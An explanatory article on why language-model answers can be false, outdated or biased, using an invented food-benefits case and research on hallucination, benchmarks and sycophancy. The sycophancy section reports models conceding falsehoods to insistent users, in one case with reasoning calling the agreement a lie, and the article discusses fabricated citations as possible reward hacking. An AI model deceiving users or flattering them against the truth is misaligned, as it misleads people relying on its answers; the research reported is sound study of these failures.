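# Errors, outdated knowledge and bias in language model outputs, and why they should not be the sole basis for consequential decisions

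## What can be wrong with a model's answer, and which decisions are at stake?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. People use them to look up rules, summarise documents and draft letters, and increasingly to help make decisions about other people. Some of the output is false, some is out of date, and some is harsher on one person than another for no good reason. All of it is equally fluent, so the wording does little to help readers spot these problems. How much harm they do depends on how the reader uses the answer. For example, if a benefits office relies on a wrong income limit, a family can lose its money for food.

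### From training text to an answer

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes the stages in which developers build these systems. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and the model repeatedly predicts the next word from the words before it. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

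The result is a "base model" that can continue almost any text in a fitting style. Any information it can give about food benefits is spread across its weights rather than stored in a separate file of facts, and is a by-product of learning to predict sentences about the subject. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

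Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers, reward it for outputs that human raters prefer, and reward it for correct solutions to tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and computer code. The last method works well for those tasks but is harder to apply to a question like whether a cousin who sleeps on the sofa belongs to an applicant's household.

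When someone types a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Many current models first generate intermediate working, called a "chain of thought", in the same way. This process doesn't include checking the answer against the facts unless a developer adds a step to do so.

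A model that answers from memory relies only on its weights, which reflect text from before its knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. With retrieval, the system first searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, next to the question. This gives the model more information without changing its weights. Bengio and colleagues note that access to databases of recent facts lets developers keep a product up to date without repeating all of pretraining.

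In *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), Vals AI, a company that tests models, examined how search affects answers about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food benefit once known as food stamps. Search helps with state or county policies that the training text hardly covered and with rules that changed after training. But it can supply only published information, and models did poorly when the answer depended on how a local office handles a missed interview or a lost benefit card. Even with search, a model can misread a passage or fill in from memory what the passage lacks, and readers see no difference on the screen between remembered and retrieved information.

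### One applicant, three defects

Suppose it is November 2026, in a US state that applies the standard federal income test for SNAP. A benefits officer is handling an application from a woman with two children who moved to the state in September. She earns $2,920 a month before deductions and meets every other condition. The officer asks an AI assistant whether the move matters and what the income limit is, and asks it to summarize her file.

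Asked about the applicant's move, the assistant replies that new residents must live in the state for 90 days before they qualify, and it cites a regulation number. No such rule exists, and federal regulations forbid states from imposing one. This is a hallucination, which OpenAI defines as a plausible but false statement generated by a language model. Some official documents call it confabulation. Much of the harm comes from the plausibility. An officer could easily believe this answer, because waiting periods are common in public administration and a regulation number looks like something a person has checked.

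The assistant gives the income limit as $2,888. *SNAP* (Ward, 2025), the federal notice of limits for the year to 30 September 2026, set that figure for a household of three in the 48 contiguous states. The next year's notice, *SNAP* (USDA, 2026), raised it to $2,960 from 1 October. The applicant's income is $32 over the old limit but $40 under the current one, so an officer who trusts the assistant refuses a household that passes the test. An answer like this, which was once true but no longer is when the question is asked, is called outdated.

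The summary states that she "has repeatedly failed to report changes on time". Given an identical file under a name more common in another ethnic group, the assistant instead writes that she "reported two changes late while starting a new job". The file records two late reports and a new job, so an officer could defend either sentence. If the difference recurs across many such pairs, it is bias, meaning a systematic difference in output that favours or disfavours a group or viewpoint without a relevant reason.

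That definition counts only patterns, because a single harsh summary may result from the random choice between tokens. It also excludes different answers that reflect relevant differences between people. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client who wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The rules allow this only for clients who are elderly or disabled, so an assistant that gave every client the same answer would be wrong for some of them.

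Although the case is invented, its elements are real. Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that US states are increasingly using AI in these programmes, while advocates see little evidence of safeguards. Gosciak and colleagues worked with the maker of a chatbot built for caseworkers in Los Angeles, and found that the chatbot answered 85% of their multiple-choice SNAP questions correctly. Those caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide their claims, but a client who is told "you won't qualify" may never apply. In the Vals AI test, where a model talks with a simulated applicant and can search the web, Claude Opus 5 had the best score on 12 October 2026, at 76.93%.

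The uneven summary also has a close real counterpart. Care services in the US and UK use language models to condense long case notes, and Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, compared summaries of the same records with the person's gender switched. Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* reproduces one pair, about an 84-year-old living alone. Google's Gemma model described the man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". From the same notes, it described the woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". Neither summary looks wrong by itself, and Rickman needed 29,616 pairs, from the records of 617 people, to show a pattern. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such pattern. Both models are older, and the study measured the wording of summaries, not the care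 people received.

No single check catches all of these errors. The officer can catch the invented waiting period by looking up the regulation and finding that it does not exist or covers something else. Looking up the income limit can fail, because a search for $2,888 leads to a genuine government notice containing that number. The officer also has to check when the figure took effect and whether a later one has replaced it. The harsh summary would pass both checks, because every statement in it matches the file and the file is current. Detecting the bias requires changing only the applicant's name, running both versions many times and seeing whether the tone shifts. An officer with one applicant at the desk cannot do that, but the agency that buys the assistant or an outside researcher can.

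Reducing one defect therefore does not necessarily reduce the others. For example, a model that never invented a rule could still quote last year's limit. Even with perfect access to this year's notices, it could describe one group of applicants more coldly than another.

### False to the world, false to the document

Researchers also distinguish errors of factuality, which conflict with the world, from errors of faithfulness, which conflict with a document the model was given to work from. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives an example of a faithfulness error in which a model's summary says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports that the regulator approved it in 2019. A summary can also add claims that are not in the source. In an example from *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation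 of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a summary of an article about Paris adds that the city is home to Europe's largest rainforest. Contradictions are often easier to detect, since a checker can compare the two texts. Checking an addition may require a search elsewhere, because the source does not cover the point.

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. Some use it only for output that doesn't match the evidence the model was supposed to use, and treat factuality as a separate matter. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts this distinction. OpenAI defines the term more broadly, and closer to ordinary speech, as a plausible but false statement. The narrower definition has a practical advantage, because judging whether output is faithful to that evidence takes only the evidence and the output, whereas judging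 factuality takes an outside authority on what is true.

An answer can be faithful to its source and still be wrong. Suppose the officer's assistant uses retrieval and its search returns the 2025 notice. The assistant reports a limit of $2,888, which matches the notice, and a link beside the answer would lead the officer to a page that confirms it. But the correct limit for November 2026 is $2,960. The assistant could also ignore the old notice and produce the correct figure from somewhere else, in which case its answer would be right but unfaithful. So when a vendor advertises a low rate of unfaithful summaries, a buyer learns how closely the product follows its documents, but not whether those documents are correct and current.

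Deliberate deception is a different problem from either of these. A person who lies says something they believe is false in order to mislead the listener. In AI, researchers look for something comparable, such as intermediate working in which the system reaches the correct answer and then gives a false one in pursuit of a goal. A model can hallucinate without doing any of this. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong, which suggests it was guessing. OpenAI attributes such guesses to how models learn from text and to tests that score a lucky guess above "I don't know". The applicant loses her benefit either way, but an investigator should look for a motive if the answer was a lie and for missing information if it was a guess.

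### What turns an answer into a decision

A consequential decision is one with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone's health, liberty, work, money, education or rights. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a state law whose main duties begin on 1 January 2027, uses the term for decisions about access to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services including public benefits. It excludes routine scheduling and customer-service triage. It also broadly excludes tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer without producing a score, recommendation or other influential inference. Rickman's paired summaries give some reason for unease about this last exemption, even though somebody has to condense long files. Colorado's list also omits policing and criminal courts, which the wider definition covers under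 liberty.

The officer's decision is consequential, but how much it depends on the assistant's output can vary. If she uses the output as a lead, it only tells her where to look. She reads about the 90-day rule, checks the regulations, finds nothing and moves on, having lost only a few minutes. A lead can still do harm by omission if she looks only where it points. If she uses the summary as one input among several, she also considers the payslips, the interview notes and the file itself. The summary may influence her judgement, but the other evidence can outweigh it. An output becomes the sole basis when it settles the decision without independent evidence, or without a reviewer who is able and willing to change the result.

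A human signature alone does not move an output out of that last position. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance for US federal agencies, Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor asks what "in fact supplies the justification" for a decision (Kupor, 2026). If an official reads an AI summary of a job application but also reviews the full application, and would reach the same result from the source documents alone, the summary merely informs her. If officials in practice approve whatever the system produces, the output is a principal basis for the decision, regardless of the written procedure. "Principal basis" is the wording of the White House budget office, OMB, and it sets a lower bar than sole basis, since an output can be the main reason for a decision without being the only one. Data-protection laws that depend on the word "solely" raise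 separate arguments.

Kupor's test applies to whole decisions, but the same question can be asked about each fact within a decision. Suppose an officer checks the applicant's wages against her payslips, confirms who lives in the household, interviews her, and takes only the income limit from the assistant. Almost everything else in the file rests on independent evidence, but the refusal depends on comparing an income of $2,920 with a limit of $2,888, and nobody has checked the limit.

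## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

The assistant in the benefits office cited a 90-day waiting period that no regulation contains, so it cannot have copied the rule from one. A leading explanation of such answers comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward a guess over an "I don't know". They prove the first claim mathematically, but the second is about how an industry behaves, and experiments from 2026 only partly support it.

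### Sorting statements and producing them

Kalai and colleagues begin with a task that is easier than writing, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Imagine a pile in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. The share of the pile that this rule gets wrong is the misclassification rate. The theorem connects it to the share of errors in what the same model generates:

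generated error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The factor of two arises because the model generates any error above the threshold at least twice as often as that error appears in the pile. True statements can also fall below the threshold, meaning the model gives them no higher probability than a random error. These statements make up some share of the training text, and a model that has learned the text's statistics gives everything below the threshold about the same share of its output. The true statements can fill only a little of that share because each has a very low probability, so errors fill the rest.

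The ratio of valid statements to errors is the largest share of the model's output that those true statements can make up. It is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right. The other correction, δ, is the gap between how often the model generates statements whose probability it puts above the threshold and how often the training text contains them. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model that produced its high-probability statements too often or too seldom could improve its predictions by rescaling their probabilities. OpenAI cites GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards.

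Birthdays that the model has never seen illustrate the bound. If the text the model imitates always gives a date, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, each date gets 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule classifies every date as invalid. That is correct for the half of the pile that consists of errors and wrong for the other half, so the misclassification rate is one half. Doubling it gives 100%. The ratio of two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") to 364 wrong ones subtracts about half a percentage point, and δ is zero, so the error rate must be at least about 99.5%. The true rate is 364 in 365, or 99.7%.

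### Facts that follow no pattern

Models seldom misspell words, because spelling has regularities that recur throughout the training text, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from anything else about them. Kalai and Vempala (2023) published an earlier form of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not yet cover questions or "I don't know" answers. As *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains, Kalai and Vempala distinguished arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by seeing them, from systematic facts, which follow from rules. The sum 17 + 38 = 55 is systematic, while the phone number of a county benefits office is arbitrary. The capitals of countries are also arbitrary, but training text repeats them so often that models rarely get them wrong.

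Nobody can directly count the arbitrary facts a model has never seen, but a method that Alan Turing devised, and that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives an estimate. If a fifth of the birds in a naturalist's records belong to species she has recorded only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a species new to her is also about a fifth. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once indicate how many others are missing from the data altogether. A calibrated model can only guess at the missing facts, though it may get the ones it saw once right.

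The floor is approximate because the exact theorem subtracts three terms from it. The first is again δ. The second depends on the number of wrong answers and lowers the floor by half a percentage point for birthdays. The third allows for chance in the training sample and equals (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. It lowers a 20% floor by about 12 percentage points with a million examples, but by only 1.5 with 100 million. The floor can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues prove that some calibrated method makes hardly more errors than the floor requires.

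Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0 to about 50%. This slower rise is consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, rose too. They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In one of these models, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40% without harming accuracy. The repetition made the model overconfident about facts it had learned well, and so less likely to produce ones it had not. In two GPT-2 models, however, repetition helped only at the start of training and made things worse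 at the end. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the facts were artificially tidy.

Invented references are harder to explain this way. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a real article's title usually appears in many places, and few titles should occur only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops a related idea into a rival theory, in which a model with limited memory must give some false statements the same high confidence as true ones, even if it uses that memory as well as possible. If that theory is right, repeating facts more often would not remove every error.

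### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, said in a talk about it that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. He and his colleagues think it has not done so because of how developers score their models.

Suppose a model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Guessing therefore earns 0.6 points on average, and even a guess with a 5% chance of being right would score higher on average than abstaining.

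Now let an error cost t/(1−t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants before the model answers. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. The same guess now yields 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. If its chance of being right were 80%, guessing would yield 0.2 and it should answer. The two choices break even at exactly 75%. (The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

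Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests, but its instructions may still lead the model to score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they may reject a more cautious version. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini, a later model, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each error subtracted a point, GPT-5-mini would score −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56. When the prompt stated that only correct answers earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook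 o4-mini on accuracy as well.

For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer. In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the questions didn't state a penalty, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy in all four models (Grok 4 fell from 49% to 36%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When they did, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty from 0 to 9. At zero penalty, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

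In the same experiment, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better to answer nothing. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. An experiment on models that are already trained also cannot settle whether accuracy scores made them guess. Testing that requires changing the reward during training.

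Several groups did so in 2026, mostly on smaller models. *KARL* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on factual questions with a reward only for correct answers. The model became more accurate and stopped abstaining entirely, as the incentive argument predicts. With a fixed reward for abstaining, it instead began to decline questions before it had explored which ones it could answer. In a programming experiment in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a reward of 0.1 points for abstaining led a model to decline 97.5% of its tasks and solve 1.5%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a better balance, in which moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers with little loss in performance, especially in larger models. Rewards can therefore change how much a model guesses, but it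 is hard to set them so that the model abstains the right amount.

For invented citations, the link to rewards is less certain. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve open-weight models at different stages of training 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations also raised the rate much more in post-trained models than in base models. These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that merely look well sourced. Naboulsi also preregistered a more specific prediction, that the rise would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, but it failed. A model that has learned to follow instructions may also supply citations simply because the user asked for them. Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven".

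### Errors with the right information at hand

Models can also give false answers when they have learned the facts they need. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a model asked to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein for a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity may still pick Einstein, because training text links him so strongly with relativity. Across eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37%. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

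The classification bound can account for this because it also covers models that fit a learnable pattern badly, but the floor for facts seen once cannot, since the model had the facts here. Similarly, a benefits assistant could state the rule on medical travel costs correctly when asked, then misapply it to a client who is neither elderly nor disabled.

Models can also answer a question even when they contain information indicating that it has no answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten open models just before the first word of each reply, comparing each model's preference for the most likely opening of an answer with that for the most likely opening of an "I don't know". The models shifted towards abstaining when a question had no answer, which shows that they contained information about whether it could be answered. Yet on average they still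 leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components that act early in the calculation pushed towards an answer, and later ones that pushed the other way were often too weak to reverse it. Adding a small program that read these components made the choice between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more accurate. The main experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

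Real training text also contains falsehoods, which Kalai and colleagues leave out to show that errors arise without them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) puts the error rate in training data at 2–3%. Models can repeat these errors, although OpenAI notes that post-training reduces some, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Questions and users that mislead the model

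The wording of a question can make a false answer more likely. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as "Battle for Wagner", and checked that none of them appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six open models treated these things as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they exist, and 33.4% of the time when asked what the name means, which presumes that it refers to something. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 to 73.3% for Gemma 3, and some of the models that accepted fewer invented names also declined more questions about real things.

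A benefits officer can make the same mistake by asking a model, "How long must new residents wait?" The question assumes a waiting period, and if there is none, a model that accepts the assumption has to invent a length. Asking "Does it matter that she moved here in September?" allows the model to answer no.

A user can also talk a model out of a correct answer. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a stubborn user who held a false belief and challenged another model for up to 25 turns. Within five turns, four commercial models ended up asserting the falsehood on 25% to 51% of 100 questions that contained a false assumption. By turn 25, the share had reached 65% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5, 92% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.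 Each figure includes 2 to 8 percentage points from questions the model got wrong at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, and a human annotator agreed with its verdicts 88% of the time. Few people would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are probably closer to ordinary use.

Ignorance does not explain most of these reversals. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's intermediate working, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the reversals they analysed. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro first explained correctly that the sensors detect metal, then agreed with the user at turn 12. Its working described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. This is closer to deception than to the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe.

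However, a changed answer isn't always a bad sign. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models on moral questions and arithmetic, and compared each challenged reply with a replay that omitted the challenge. In arithmetic, one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. On moral questions, pushback changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when a model had given mixed answers to the same question than when it had always given the same answer. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers in either case. Uncertainty therefore seems to make models more likely to guess and easier to sway, though some models also changed answers that had been consistent.

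### Does longer reasoning help?

Working through a problem in steps before answering helps a model when those steps can lead to the answer. In 2025, OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few chunks, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. OpenAI also says its GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning.

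A model cannot work out a person's birthday by reasoning if the date was not in its training data. It should decline to answer, but reasoning does not reliably lead it to do so. Jung and Gonen found that reasoning models were often worse than smaller general-purpose models at declining questions about invented things. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) attributes this to training. Reasoning models are trained on mathematics and programming tasks that a program can check, and these tasks reward a correct result but never a decision not to answer. The paper connects this to an experiment by Yin in which training on school mathematics problems led to hallucinations about software tools, a different task. If that explanation holds, the training that makes a model better at mathematics also makes it more likely to answer rather than decline.

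### Is hallucination inevitable?

Mohsin and colleagues say that every language model must make some errors. In their main proof, they number all possible models and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as different from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as different from model 2's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. Another of their proofs uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever finish running. No single method can answer this correctly for every program.

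These proofs do not account for models that decline to answer. The first counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and the second allows the model to answer only yes or no. Neither proof shows how often a model will err on questions people actually ask. OpenAI offers a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers never hallucinates if it says "I don't know" to everything else.

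The classification bound does not constrain such a program because its δ is too large. In the birthday example, a model that always says "I don't know" puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the text it was trained to imitate. This makes δ equal to 1, so the bound no longer implies a minimum error rate. The theorem therefore shows that a model cannot be both calibrated in the pretraining sense and free of errors about facts it could not learn, but it allows for an error-free assistant that post-training has moved away from imitating text.

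A model that declines to answer gives up coverage. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that abstaining on every question trivially prevents hallucination, so the useful question is how many questions an error-free system can still answer. Work on language generation finds a similar tradeoff. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) treats a language as a set of valid strings that a program must learn from examples. For many collections of languages, a program that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid strings or miss part of the valid range. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) refines this result by constructing cases where the error rate has a minimum that reducing breadth cannot lower, and breadth has a maximum that allowing more errors cannot raise.

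*Innovation* (2026) gives a lower bound on how often a model's new statements are false. For example, if only 1 in 100 plausible statements outside the training data is true, and nothing in the data helps to tell which, then on average at least 99% of the model's new statements will be false. A model that only repeats what it has seen avoids these errors, but it could not draft a letter about a new applicant. The assumption that the data does not help fails for systematic facts, because a model that has learned to add can be right about sums it has never seen.

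A benefits office could use an assistant that answers only from a checked set of current rules and declines all other questions. Such an assistant would be less likely to invent a waiting period. But when the rules did not cover a question, such as how the local office handles a missed interview, the officer would have to ask a colleague.

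## How often are current models wrong?

Suppose a benefits officer asks an assistant 100 questions. It answers 70 correctly and 10 wrongly, and says it doesn't know the answer to the other 20. The 10 wrong answers are 10% of all the questions, 12.5% of the 80 it answered, and 33% of the 30 it didn't answer correctly. A vendor could publish any of these as its hallucination rate. Other tests count individual claims within an answer, or whole pieces of work, so two published rates are comparable only if both are the same kind of error divided by the same kind of total.

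### Answers from memory

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026 by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, measures what models can recall without search. Each model answers 3,000 questions once, without tools, on business, health, law, software, science and the humanities (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original version was built. A program drew questions from authoritative sources and kept those that only an expert would be able to answer. Models were told to answer only if they were confident, and a second model graded the replies. When a question asked for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 was correct, 25 was partly correct and 28.0 was incorrect. A reply of "I'm not certain" counted as not attempting the question.

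Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from these grades:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference is the share of questions it got wrong, 12%. It declined or only partly answered another 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore about 57% (12 out of 21). The published accuracy and net score are rounded, so the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in eight of its answers was wrong.

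Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. They answered fewer than 4% of all the questions incorrectly, but they also answered fewer correctly than Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different settings, and the third is 64. The Gemini models' net scores are no higher than that, so with a 4% hallucination rate their accuracy can be at most about 66%. If one of them had an accuracy of 60%, it would be wrong on 4% of the remaining 40%, or 1.6% of all questions. About one in 39 of the answers it gave would then be wrong.

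Accuracy matters most to someone who checks every answer, and Fable 5.2 is the better choice for that person. For someone who acts on answers without checking them, the share of wrong answers among those the model gives matters more, and the Gemini models do better on that measure. The hallucination rate is most useful to the designer of a system that searches, or passes the question to a person, whenever the model declines to answer. The rate can be misleading on its own, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

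The net score subtracts one point for each error. Under the formula of Kalai and colleagues, that penalty suits a reader who wants an answer whenever the model is at least 50% confident. An officer deciding whether to refuse a family money for food should set a higher threshold. At a threshold of 75%, each error subtracts three points, and Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43. The Gemini model, with its assumed 60% accuracy, would score about 55 and rank above Fable 5.2 instead of below it.

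Recall has improved quickly. When Jackson and colleagues published the first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but a hallucination rate of 81%. Version 1.1 dropped the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the rise in the best score to 67. Memorisation of the questions that Artificial Analysis had made public does not seem to explain it either, since 86 models scored almost the same on those as on the private ones. The questions are deliberately obscure, so Fable 5.2 would presumably get far fewer than 12% of everyday questions wrong.

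### Answers with citations

Most assistants can now search, which changes how often they are wrong. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, published by Hacks/Hackers, reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, answered 30.6% of one set of questions correctly from memory and 73.2% of another set with search. Because the questions differed, the gap is only a rough guide to how much search helped.

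*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it gave the same questions to models with and without web access. The questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and deliberately ask for little-known details. After the first answer, a language model playing the user asked two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the model under test had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looked up a sample of the claims. A claim failed if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. In programming, a whole response failed if it included an invented package, function or installation command.

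| Share that failed | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases (claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers (claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines (claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming (responses) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

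Search cut failures sharply for medical guidelines and research papers. For legal cases, it helped Opus 4.5 somewhat but did not help GPT-5.2. The averages don't show these differences, and they also combine percentages of claims with percentages of responses.

On the research questions, Fan and colleagues measured separately how often a claim had a bad reference and how often it went beyond what the cited source supported. Search reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But even with search, 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's went beyond what the source supported. One reason may be that the models often found a paper but couldn't open its PDF. For example, one response cited a real paper about a test called SimpleQA for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires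 answers that do not change over time. A benefits officer who checks that a cited regulation exists has therefore ruled out only the less common kind of error.

These percentages measure faithfulness to a cited source, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a failure. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims that two people had checked, its verdict on whether the source supported the claim matched theirs 87.9% of the time. In the three subjects with citations, failures were more common in longer conversations, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the bad references in a first answer turned up again later.

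Newer tests of professional work are stricter about a single error. In a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, models produce documents for 120 tasks across 24 areas of practice. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. That seems right, since lawyers have cited invented cases in court. A medical test described in the Artificial Analysis methodology covers long patient records. An answer passes only if at least two of three graders find it complete and see no claim that contradicts the record. The failure rate on such tests would be far higher than the share of false sentences, because one false sentence can make a long document fail.

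### Invented software packages

Errors are unusually easy to check when a model recommends a software package, because the package either exists or it doesn't. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from public registries. If a model suggests a name that nobody has registered, an attacker can register a malicious package under that name and wait for someone to install it.

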